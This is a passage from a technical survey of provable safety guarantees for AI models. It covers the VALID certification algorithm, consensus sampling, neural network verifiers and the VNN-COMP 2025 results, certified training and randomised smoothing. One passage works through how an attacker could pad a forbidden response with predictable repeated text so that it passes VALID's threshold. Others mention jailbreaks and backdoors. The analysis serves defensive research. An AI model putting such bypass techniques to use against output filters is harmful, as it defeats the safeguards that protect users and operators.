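Here L(y|x) is the probability that the model responds to x with y. BEAVER, the verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues, instead bounds the total probability of all responses to a fixed prompt that violate the constraint.

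The algorithm that produces these certificates is called VALID. It uses two language models, a capable general model L and a small guide model G. The developer trains G from scratch on text from the target domain only. G calculates how probable a response is as a piece of domain text, without seeing the prompt. The developer also chooses a threshold k and a maximum number of attempts T. For each prompt x, VALID does the following:

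1. It samples a response y from L and counts its tokens, N.
2. It computes log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)), which is large if y is much more probable under L than under G.
3. If the result is at most kN, it returns y.
4. Otherwise it tries again. After T rejected responses, it returns "Abstained".

The threshold grows with N because the log ratio does. Suppose L gives each token in two responses a probability of 0.1. If G gives each token in the first response 0.05, the log ratio grows by 1 per token. If G gives each token in the second response 0.01, the log ratio grows by about 3.3 per token. With k = 2, VALID accepts the first response and rejects the second at any length.

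The proof takes only a few lines. If y fails the test for a prompt, VALID never returns it for that prompt. If y passes, then L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN)·G(y), and L(y|x) is the chance that L proposes y in a given attempt. Since there are at most T attempts, the probability that VALID returns y is at most

2^(kN) · T · G(y)

The prompt x does not appear in this formula, so the bound holds for every prompt, including jailbreaks that nobody has written yet. It also holds regardless of how L was trained.

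A prompt such as "Repeat after me: The cow drinks milk" makes the repeated sentence very probable under L, which increases the ratio and leads VALID to reject the sentence. An attacker who wants a particular forbidden response has to find a prompt that keeps the response's probability under L low enough for VALID to accept it.

The guide's probabilities determine whether the bound is useful. For a response of 20 tokens with k = 3 and T = 5, the factor 2^(kN)·T is 2⁶⁰ × 5, or about 5.8 × 10¹⁸. If the guide gives each token a probability of 0.01, then G(y) is 10⁻⁴⁰ and the bound is about 6 × 10⁻²². If it gives each token 0.2, G(y) is about 10⁻¹⁴ and the bound is about 60,000, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 1. The bound tightens as responses get longer if the typical token probability is below 2⁻ᵏ, which is 0.125 here. Short responses therefore get weak certificates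 even when the guide gives them a low probability. At 0.01 per token, the bound for a forbidden response of three tokens is about 1 in 400.

### Certificate sizes and the cost in refusals

Emde and colleagues tested VALID in three domains: Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. For the first two, L was a fine-tuned version of Gemma-2-2b, an open model with about two billion parameters. For medical questions, it was Llama-3-8B, which has about eight billion. The guides had 34 to 184 million parameters. The forbidden responses came from other datasets, including film reviews and an old Bible for the plays, and general-knowledge questions for the medical system.

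With k set so that VALID wrongly rejected 10% of responses from the target domain, 95% of the sampled forbidden responses in all three domains had an atomic certificate below 10⁻¹⁰. A domain certificate is harder to achieve because a single ε must cover the worst response in the sample. In the medical test, VALID had to reject 15% of good responses to achieve a domain certificate of 10⁻⁵ with one attempt. Allowing five attempts roughly halved false rejections at many thresholds but made the bound five times larger.

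VALID's effect on medical accuracy depended on the benchmark. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, Llama-3-8B answered 73.4% correctly without VALID. When Emde and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if VALID also accepted the benchmark's written explanation, the score fell to 66.7% with a certificate of 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7% with 10⁻¹⁰. They had trained the guide on PubMedQA's training data, which probably helped. On medical questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, the score was 37.1% at ε = 1, where the certificate guarantees nothing, and 14.1% at 10⁻¹⁰. Emde and colleagues attribute these weaker results to differences between the two sets of questions. A real service would face the same problem whenever its users phrased things differently from the guide's training text.

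A developer could avoid all rejections by deploying the guide alone, but the guide would be much less capable. On an artificial sorting task, a small model trained only on the target domain produced valid sequences 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the general model.

### One response or all of them

A domain certificate limits the probability of each forbidden response separately. Developers usually want to know the probability of getting *any* forbidden response, which is the sum over the whole set and can be far larger. For example, a text on tax fraud with 30 places where either of two words would do has 2³⁰ versions, or slightly more than a billion. A model that always gave this advice, choosing each word at random, would produce each version with a probability just under 10⁻⁹. It would satisfy a domain certificate of 10⁻⁹ on these texts even though it gave forbidden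 advice every time.

Emde and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the probability of producing any response in F, the set of forbidden responses, would require summing the bounds for the individual responses. They consider this intractable because F is enormous and hard to describe precisely, so they use the largest individual bound instead. But they treat this bound as if it were the sum when they recommend an ε of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that can tolerate one forbidden response a year.

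This recommendation works for a single response. At 10 requests a second, the service answers about 315 million a year, so a response with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would appear about 0.3 times a year on average. But if the developer's sample of F contains 1,000 responses, each with that probability, the certificate allows about 315 of them a year. It also doesn't limit forbidden responses outside the sample. The certificate therefore doesn't support the "once per year" reading unless only about three responses concern the operator.

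The total probability of forbidden responses can be bounded in principle. VALID adapts a method from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023), which limits how much more probable any output can be than under a "safe" model that has never seen a given copyrighted work. Adding this inequality over every output in a set limits the set's total probability, and the same step works for VALID. With the settings above, the total probability of all forbidden 20-token responses is at most 5.8 × 10¹⁸ times their total probability under the guide. To keep the total below one in a million, the guide would have to give all these responses together a probability of less than about 2 × 10⁻²⁵, and nobody can check that it does without a usable description of F.

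*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) bounds the total, but in a weaker sense. The developer uses several models and assumes that s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm picks a model at random, samples a response from it, and computes the probability of that response under every model. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all of them. If three models give a response probabilities of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.5, and s is 2, the chance of acceptance is 0.02/0.18, or about 11%. After R rejected attempts, the algorithm abstains.

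For any prompt and any set of unsafe responses, the algorithm's total chance of producing one is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. The bound holds without anyone having to define the unsafe set, but it depends on how those models behave on the same prompt. If their average risk is one in a million and R is 10, the limit is one in 100,000. If a jailbreak works on all the models and raises their risk to 50%, the limit is 5, which guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to be more useful against backdoors, which an attacker would have to plant in several models, than against jailbreaks that work on many models.

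### The forbidden set and the guide

Nobody can list all of F, so Emde and colleagues compute the domain certificate from a sample of it. Their project page describes the 10⁻¹⁰ certificate as covering "a finite set of out-of-domain responses". The formula also gives a valid bound for any other response, but that bound may be much larger than ε. The sample depends on a judge's decisions about what is forbidden, so the judge's errors carry over to the certificate.

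Some choices in the experiments made the certificates look stronger. In the medical test, the researchers focused on responses of at least 10 tokens because shorter ones were often ambiguous. This removed the responses for which the bound is usually weakest. For computer science news, they reported the highest likelihoods using the sample's 99.99th percentile instead of its maximum, because a few meaningless strings, such as "Nanaimo British Columbia" repeated many times, had the highest probabilities under both models.

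An attacker could also use such strings to get around the threshold. Suppose an attacker makes L almost certain to produce a forbidden text of 20 tokens, and the guide gives each token a probability of 0.01. The log ratio is about 133 and the threshold at k = 3 is 60, so VALID rejects the text. Now suppose the attacker gets L to add 25 tokens of repetition that both models predict almost perfectly. The log ratio hardly changes, but the threshold rises to 135, so VALID accepts the longer text. The certificate remains correct, but its bound for this text is about 200, which places no limit on a probability. A sample of F that contained only the unpadded text would not reveal the problem. Emde and colleagues argue that attacks on VALID are hard in practice because the attacker cannot see the guide's probabilities.

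The guide G does not see the prompt, which makes the bound possible but also means that VALID cannot evaluate a response in context. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year". This is a good answer to "How often is a tax report due?" and a bad one to "How often should I shower?", but G gives it the same probability in both cases. They suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question in its response, so that the answer to the second question would contain the word "shower".

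A more serious limitation for safety is that harmful text can closely resemble the domain, and the guide measures that resemblance. Advice to double a dose of medicine uses nearly the same words as advice to halve it. Emde and colleagues say that a guide with limited understanding may be unable to tell such sentences apart, and conclude that VALID probably cannot align a model, as opposed to keeping it on topic.

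The method also depends on a narrow domain. A general assistant has to discuss chemistry, law, medicine and computer security, so its guide would need training text on all of them. That guide would assign many harmful responses about the same probability as ordinary ones. If their tokens had a typical probability of 0.2, the bound would exceed 1, as in the calculation above. Lowering k would bring the bound back below 1, but VALID would then also reject many useful responses.

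### A model that always refuses

If k were low enough, VALID would abstain on every prompt and satisfy any domain certificate, however small ε is, as long as "Abstained" is not itself forbidden. Kalai and colleagues also treat an algorithm that always abstains as safe by definition. A guarantee that limits only harmful output therefore needs a separate measure of usefulness, such as the share of good responses rejected. VALID rejected 15% of good medical responses to reach a certificate of 10⁻⁵.

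Whether refusing is safe depends on the application. A tax chatbot can refuse with little harm, but a collision-avoidance system has to choose some manoeuvre, and a health chatbot that refuses when someone describes the symptoms of a heart attack could delay treatment. The developer can add a constraint that requires a helpful response in such cases, but software would then have to recognise those cases from the prompt, so checking the output alone would not be enough.

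## Proofs over a bounded set of inputs

Developers often want to know whether a trained network satisfies a constraint without having its outputs corrected or blocked. A verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input within a stated region whose output violates the constraint. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. If the verifier can show that none exists, it has proven that the network satisfies the constraint for every input in the region.

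### The ACAS Xu networks

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified aircraft hardware. They then trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 MB.

There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has about 13,000 parameters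 and 300 units called ReLUs in six layers. A ReLU computes max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of values from the layer before.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten constraints, which they called properties. Under Property 3, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The property covers a five-dimensional box of inputs: the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the intruder lies within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, the two aircraft have almost exactly opposite headings, and both are flying at close to top speed. A counterexample would be any point in this box where "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, because the network advises the option with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could still have missed such a point.

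### Searching with a solver

Software can quickly decide whether a set of linear equations and inequalities has a solution. A ReLU has two linear pieces. When its input z is positive, the ReLU is active and returns z, and when z is negative, it is inactive and returns 0. If a verifier fixes the state of every ReLU, the network becomes linear and a standard solver can search it.

Consider a network with one input and two ReLUs:

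y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose the constraint is y ≤ 1 for every x in [−1, 1]. A counterexample would be an x in that range with y > 1. If the first ReLU is active and the second inactive, y = x, which is at most 1. If the states are reversed, y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two ReLUs can share a state only at x = 0, where y = 0. No case contains a counterexample, so the constraint holds.

This takes four cases for two ReLUs, and would take 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, for the 300 in an ACAS Xu network. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case, but a good method can skip most of the cases in practice.

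Reluplex delays splitting into cases for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems that starts from trial values and repairs one violated condition at a time. Katz and colleagues gave each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and let their values temporarily violate the ReLU function. In their worked example, which uses the equations of the small network above, the algorithm checks whether an x between 0 and 1 can give a y between 0.5 and 1. Every variable starts at 0. The algorithm raises y to 0.5, then raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5 so that the sum is right. That ReLU's input is still 0, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5 as well, then sets x to 0.5 to match. The second ReLU now has an input of −0.5 and an output of 0, which is correct for a ReLU. The algorithm has found a solution, x = 0.5, without splitting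 on either ReLU.

In the ACAS Xu experiments, Reluplex split on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. It also repeatedly recalculated the range of values each variable could take. If the range showed that a ReLU's input could only be positive, or only negative, the ReLU's state was settled without a split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the others.

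Five general-purpose solvers and Reluplex were tested on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours per query. None of the general-purpose solvers answered more than three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. Proving the safety properties took much longer. Reluplex proved property 3 for all 42 networks to which it applied in a total of about eight hours. Property 1 limits the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four.

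Some of the searches found counterexamples. Under Property 8, a network used after a "weak left" advisory must either repeat that advice or give "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation is large. After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither, and the researchers planned to retrain it. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the fault was in the constraint. The researchers decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are deliberately biased towards repeating their previous advice.

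Katz and colleagues proved their method sound and complete, although their program used rounded arithmetic, which weakens the guarantee.

### Interval bounds

A faster method computes a range that is certain to contain every possible output, then checks whether that range satisfies the constraint. With interval bounds, the software computes the range one layer at a time. It finds the smallest possible value of a weighted sum by using each input's lower limit where the weight is positive and its upper limit where the weight is negative. The largest value uses the opposite limits. Passing the result through a ReLU replaces any negative limit with 0. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network a few times.

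In the small network, x lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie in [0, 1], and their sum lies in [0, 2]. The true range of y is [0, 1]. An output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time, but the calculation treats the two ReLUs as if they had separate inputs.

The method is sound because the interval it computes contains every output the network can produce. The interval [0, 2] therefore proves the constraint y ≤ 3. But the interval can be wider than the true range of outputs, which makes the method incomplete. The constraint y ≤ 1.5 is true, but [0, 2] cannot prove it, so the verifier returns "unknown". In a deep network, the excess width can build up from layer to layer until the interval is useless.

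### Linear bounds

CROWN and related methods reduce this problem by keeping track of how each value depends on the input. They enclose each ReLU between two straight lines. If its input z lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, the upper line joins the ends of the curve:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The lower line is ReLU(z) ≥ αz, where α can be any slope from 0 to 1.

On [−1, 1], the upper lines for ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. Adding them cancels x and leaves y ≤ 1. With α = 0 for both ReLUs, the lower bound is 0. Linear bounds therefore give the exact range, [0, 1], without splitting the problem into cases. In a deeper network, the software works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with the appropriate line until it has a linear function of the inputs alone, whose extreme values over a box are easy to calculate.

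The choice of α affects precision but not soundness, since every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. Suppose the constraint is y + x/2 ≥ 0. With α = 0 for both ReLUs, the lower bound is x/2, which can be as low as −0.5, so the verifier returns "unknown". With α = 0.5 for the second ReLU, the lower bound is −x/2 + x/2 = 0, which proves the constraint. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the verifier α,β-CROWN, which runs these calculations on graphics processors and finds good bounds by gradient ascent, much as training finds good parameters.

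Linear bounds are still incomplete. For example, the output of the network h = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, and stays there. On [−1, 1], interval bounds give an upper limit of 1 and the best pair of lines gives 0.75. Neither limit is tight enough to prove that h ≤ 0.6, even though h never exceeds 0.5.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound divides a region whenever the bounds are too loose, then computes new bounds for each part. Splitting [−1, 1] at 0 tightens the interval bounds for the first network. On [−1, 0], ReLU(x) is always 0 and ReLU(−x) lies in [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 1]. The bounds on y are the same for [0, 1], so the combined bounds match the true range.

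For the network h, linear bounds also need only one split, at 0. On the left half, h is 0. On the right half, the first ReLU equals x and the second is at least x − 0.5, so h ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Interval bounds would need at least five pieces to prove that h ≤ 0.6. Tighter bounds take more computation per piece but can greatly reduce the number of pieces needed.

The verifier discards each piece that it proves safe and divides the others again. It stops when no pieces remain or when it finds a counterexample. On a ReLU network, it can also split on the ReLUs, assuming in one branch that a ReLU is active and in the other that it is inactive. Once every ReLU in a branch has a fixed state, a linear solver can determine exactly whether that branch is safe. The number of branches is finite, so the method is complete, but it may take too long to be practical.

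Dividing the input ranges works well for a network with five inputs, since halving all five ranges gives only 32 boxes. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each would give about 10⁹²⁵ boxes. The verifier PyRAT therefore divides the inputs of small networks but splits on ReLUs in larger ones.

Recent work reduces the number of pieces. Davis (2026) made two verifiers faster by adding lookahead, which examines the effects of possible splits before choosing one. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, added to α,β-CROWN a method for removing the parts of a subregion that cannot contain a counterexample. According to α,β-CROWN's developers, this method can cut the time needed to verify a neural controller's stability by more than half.

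### The 2025 competition

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The organisers run each team's program on rented computers of equal cost and give it a network, an input region, a constraint and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the seventh competition, but the scores discussed here are from the sixth, in July 2025.

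Eight teams submitted tools that year and one withdrew, leaving seven in the ranking. The competition had 25 benchmarks, each a set of related queries. Sixteen formed the regular track because at least half the participants had voted for them, and the other nine formed an extended track. A tool earned 10 points for a correct "holds" or "violated", earned nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100.

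α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1,566.9 out of a possible 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. It had also won every year since 2021, according to Zhou and colleagues. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools now seem to be converging on linear bounds combined with branch and bound, running on graphics processors.

The table shows how many queries α,β-CROWN settled on seven of the benchmarks.

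| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs and region | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 inputs, mostly limited ranges | 186 of 186 |
| cersyve (control systems) | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 inputs, the entire bounded range | 12 of 12 |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4,000 | 30 inputs, a box around variants of a sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| cGAN (generated images) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 inputs, small ranges | 21 of 21 |
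| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 inputs, small changes to test images | 129 of 200 |
| ViT (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 inputs, changes of at most 1/255 | 125 of 200 |
| VGG16 (image classifier) | 138 million | 150,528 inputs, from one pixel changed to all | 18 of 18 |

These shares do not measure how many real-world questions a verifier could answer. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100 and ViT benchmarks and made them harder by removing the queries that simple linear bounds could already prove. A query also counts as settled if the constraint is shown to be violated. Of the 1,080 safeNLP constraints, 433 held and 647 were violated.

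The competition also shows that a "holds" result can be wrong. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a tool loses points for a false "holds" only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. One benchmark, based on SoundnessBench, has 50 queries with hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN, whose developers had proposed the benchmark, found all 50. NeuralSAT wrongly reported "holds" for 12 queries, and another tool, CORA, for 18. Both gained points for these false proofs in the main ranking, but lost points for them under an alternative scoring that allowed a tiny numerical tolerance when checking counterexamples.

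That tolerance also changed the result on CIFAR-100. In the main ranking, a tool called NNV came first, with 190 properties declared proven. With the tolerance, 19 of those claims were wrong, and NNV's score on that benchmark fell to zero. This may be because NNV includes a method for large networks that offers only probabilistic guarantees.

SobolBox, which finished last, samples points from the region and reports "holds" if it finds no violation. On safeNLP it reported that 816 constraints held, but α,β-CROWN proved only 433 and found counterexamples to all the others. Sampling therefore missed a violation in at least 383 boxes, although each had only 30 dimensions.

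### Network size and region size

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard its queries are to settle. VGG16, the largest network in the competition, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled all 18 of its queries. The vision transformers have about 1/1,800 as many parameters, yet more than a third of their queries remained open.

Most of the computation in a proof comes from ReLUs that can be either active or inactive within the region. If a change to one pixel leaves nearly every ReLU in a fixed state, the network is almost linear in that region and needs few case splits, however large it is. A wider region leaves more ReLUs undecided. Katz and colleagues measured this effect on an ACAS Xu network by allowing all five inputs to vary by up to δ around a fixed point. At one of their points, a proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1.

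Whether a verifier can settle a query also depends on how the network represents its function. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided ReLUs. Its benchmark draws on ACAS Xu and other older test cases. α,β-CROWN settled 78% of the benchmark's queries and PyRAT settled 35%, even though PyRAT had settled all but one of the original ACAS Xu queries.

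### Proofs around test points

Most proofs for image classifiers concern local robustness. A network is locally robust at a point x, with radius δ, if it gives the same label to every input x′ whose values each differ from those of x by at most δ. For the vision transformers, δ was 1/255, one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. A proof at this radius rules out every attack on x that changes no colour value by more than one step.

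A proof of local robustness around one image does not cover images outside that small region. Suppose a developer proved local robustness around all 10,000 images in a standard test set, with 3,072 values per image and a radius of 1/255, or one brightness step. Each region would be at most 2/255 wide in every dimension, so together they would cover less than one part in 10⁶⁴⁰⁰ of the input space. That fraction exaggerates the problem, because most of the space is meaningless noise. But if a test image shows a cat, a second photograph of the cat taken a moment later will usually differ by more than one brightness step in many places, so it lies outside the proven region. A network could therefore be locally robust at every test image and still misclassify most new photographs.

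Unless a classifier gives every input the same label, inputs close to a boundary between labels cannot be locally robust. Proving local robustness at more points therefore does not establish it for every input.

Katz and colleagues proposed a global version that avoids the boundary problem by comparing scores instead of labels. It requires that whenever two inputs differ by at most δ, each of the network's scores differs by at most ε. The verifier has to analyse two copies of the network together, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and it cannot confine the search to a small region. They could verify this property only for small networks.

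### Proofs over a whole operating range

ACAS Xu permits a stronger claim because its inputs are physical quantities with known limits. Property 7 requires that the network never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. It covers every distance up to 60,760 feet, every direction and heading, and the full range of both speeds. Reluplex ran out of time on this property in 2017. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries, including this one, within a limit of 116 seconds per query.

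Most of the other properties cover much less. The box for property 3 makes up about one part in 40 million of the volume that property 7 covers. Property 1 includes all directions and headings, but its limits on distance and speed leave about one part in 5,000 of that volume. A small region can still be important, since a fast head-on approach may be rare but is exactly when the advice matters. Even together, though, the ten properties do not prove that the advice is right everywhere. Property 7 applies to only one of the 45 networks, and that network could satisfy it while still advising a weak turn in the wrong direction.

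The cersyve benchmark goes further by requiring its constraints to hold in every state within the system's bounds. Each of its networks combines a controller, a model of how the system moves, and a function that marks some states as safe. The verifier must prove that no marked state violates the safety limits and that the controller never takes the system from a marked state to an unmarked one. If both hold, a system that starts in a marked state stays safe indefinitely, provided the model of its motion is right. The systems have two to six state variables. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 queries, and the constraints held in six of them.

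A range of images is hard to specify because there is no formula for "all pictures of a car 20 metres ahead". The cGAN benchmark uses a second network to generate a picture from a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. The verifier can then analyse both networks together over ranges of these five inputs, and check that the distance estimated from the picture stays close to the distance used to generate it. The proof covers infinitely many realistic pictures, but only those that the generator can produce.

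### How far proofs reach for transformers

The networks in the ViT benchmark are transformers, like current language models, but they had to be simplified considerably to make verification feasible. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, where an attention head is a component that combines information from different parts of the input. One standard type of layer was also replaced with another that is easier to analyse. The resulting networks classified only about 60% of unaltered test images correctly. Even with these simplifications, α,β-CROWN proved only 125 of the 200 properties within the limit of 100 seconds each, while PyRAT proved 83 and NeuralSAT 67.

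Attention is difficult to verify partly because it multiplies values that all depend on the input, and then applies an exponential function. Neither operation has a finite number of linear pieces, so splitting tightens the bounds but does not reduce the network to cases that a linear solver can settle exactly. PyRAT's developers claim completeness only for ReLU networks.

The input region matters here as well. Three tools settled every query in the cGAN benchmark, which also includes vision transformers, but only five inputs varied, and only over small ranges.

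safeNLP, the only benchmark in the competition that deals with language, first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. A separate language model does the conversion, and a classifier with 4,000 parameters then decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The benchmark's authors produced variants of each sentence by changing characters, words or the whole phrasing, and drew the smallest box that contained all their numbers. A proof shows that the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box. It does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new paraphrase can land outside the box. A counterexample, in turn, may be a point that corresponds to no actual sentence.

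None of the 25 benchmarks involves proving anything about a model that generates text. Alpaca-7B, the small chatbot that Dai and colleagues trained, has about 90,000 times as many parameters as the larger of the two vision transformers.

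## Training for provable robustness, and guarantees from random noise

Verifiers analyze a network after it has been trained. Ordinary training rewards only correct outputs, so it can produce weights for which the computed bounds are too loose for the verifier to finish in time. A developer can instead train the network so that simple bounds stay tight, or add random noise to each input and prove a guarantee about the answer the network gives most often.

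### The worst input found and the worst output computed

Adversarial training and certified training both try to lower the network's loss (its error score) at the worst input within a given radius of each training example. Finding that input exactly is as hard as verification, so both methods approximate it.

Adversarial training uses an attack to search the region for inputs with a high loss, and trains on the worst one it finds. The loss on that input is at most the true worst-case loss. Certified training computes bounds, usually interval bounds, on the outputs over the whole region, and trains on the worst output those bounds allow. This loss is at least as high as the true worst-case loss, so if it is low enough, the bounds prove that no input in the region changes the label.

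Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels, and m is the score of the correct label minus the score of the other. The classifier is right when m > 0. For inputs x between −1 and 1, one network computes

m = ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1)

Both ReLUs are active throughout this range, so m is always 1. Interval bounds treat the ReLUs separately, putting the first in [1, 3] and the second in [0, 2], so they miss the cancellation and allow m to be as low as −1. A second network ignores x and always gives m = 1, and its bounds are exact. With the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^−m), ordinary and adversarial training both give the two networks a loss of 0.31. Certified training gives the first network a loss of 1.31 and the second 0.31. Certified training therefore discourages large terms that cancel, although a network may need some of those terms to tell similar images apart.

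Interval bounds have worked best in training, even though they are the loosest kind. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to their relative smoothness and continuity, which make the loss easier to minimise. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites evidence that training on interval bounds tightens them, which does not happen with other kinds.

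Recent methods mix the two losses, for example by minimising α × (certified loss) + (1 − α) × (adversarial loss). With α = 0.5, the first network above has a mixed loss of 0.81. A low mixed loss does not prove that a network is robust, because the mixture can be lower than the true worst-case loss. Proving robustness therefore requires running a verifier after training, usually one that uses branch and bound.

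### What provable robustness costs in accuracy

Researchers measure progress by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change within the radius alters the label. De Palma trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. He first trained one network adversarially. He then used a mixed loss to train a second network of the same design, and also trained it to imitate the first one's internal values. The verifier had up to 600 seconds per image.

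| Radius | Training | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under attack | Certified (first 500 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | Certified | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | Certified | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

At a radius of 2/255, or two brightness levels, the attacks failed on most of the images that the adversarially trained network had labelled correctly, but the verifier could prove almost none of them safe. Nobody knows how many would survive a stronger attack. For the certified network, only about 6% of images withstood the attacks but could not be proved safe.

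This certainty lowered ordinary accuracy by about 7 percentage points at 2/255 and 23 points at 8/255, compared with adversarial training. The loss compared with ordinary training is probably larger, since adversarial training also tends to reduce accuracy. The figures barely changed over six training runs and the full test set, with certified accuracy averaging 64.4% at 2/255 and 35.1% at 8/255. Harder tasks give much weaker results. On a reduced-size version of ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, De Palma's method labelled 28.6% of images correctly and certified 14.1%, at a radius of only 1/255.

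Published results in this field may be too optimistic. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) observe in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that researchers commonly choose training settings by looking at the test set. Every method did worse when Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate images instead. They also found that progress at a perturbation radius of 8/255 has stalled, and that plain interval training from 2019 is still competitive there.

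Certified accuracy estimates that a new photograph from the same distribution as the test images has about a 64% chance of receiving a correct label that a verifier can prove stable at 2/255. Someone must still run the verifier on that photograph to learn whether its label is provably stable. A proof shows that the label is stable, but not that it is correct, because the verifier isn't given the correct label. A picture unlike any in the training data could receive a provably stable wrong label.

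Running the verifier on every input would also be slow. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,585 hours verifying the networks from one training method at 2/255. Reducing the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds cut this to 227 hours with no real change in the results. They recommend training networks for which checks that need little computation are enough. With interval bounds, for example, a developer could check each input during use and reject any that the check can't prove safe.

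### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a "smoothed" classifier from any existing classifier, called the base classifier, without computing bounds through the network. For an image x, the smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier is most likely to give when random noise is added to x. The noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) with standard deviation σ and is added independently to each colour value.

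Suppose the base classifier labels noisy copies of x "cat" with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier answers "cat" for every image closer to x than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so the radius is about 0.64.

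The proof considers the worst case among base classifiers that label noisy copies of x "cat" with probability p. Cohen and colleagues show that this worst-case classifier divides the images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If the attacker moves the image a distance d towards that boundary, the probability of "cat" falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. In the example, a move of 0.5 reduces the probability from 90% to about 61%, and a move of 0.64 reduces it to 50%, where "cat" loses its majority. For any other base classifier with the same p, the probability after the same move is at least as high.

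Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values running from 0 to 1. An attacker with a limit of 0.64 could change a single value by 163 of its 255 brightness steps, or change all 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet picture by less than half a step each.

### From noisy copies to a certificate

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their program labels 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the majority label, then labels 100,000 fresh copies and counts how many agree with the guess. From this count it computes a lower confidence bound on p using the Clopper–Pearson method, which later sections explain. If about 90,300 copies agree, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.90, and the program reports the label with a radius of σΦ⁻¹(0.90). If the bound is one half or less, the program abstains.

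The theorem is certain once p is known, but the program relies on a bound on p estimated from samples, which can be wrong. The 0.1% error rate applies to each image separately, so the program could report around ten false certificates among 10,000 images.

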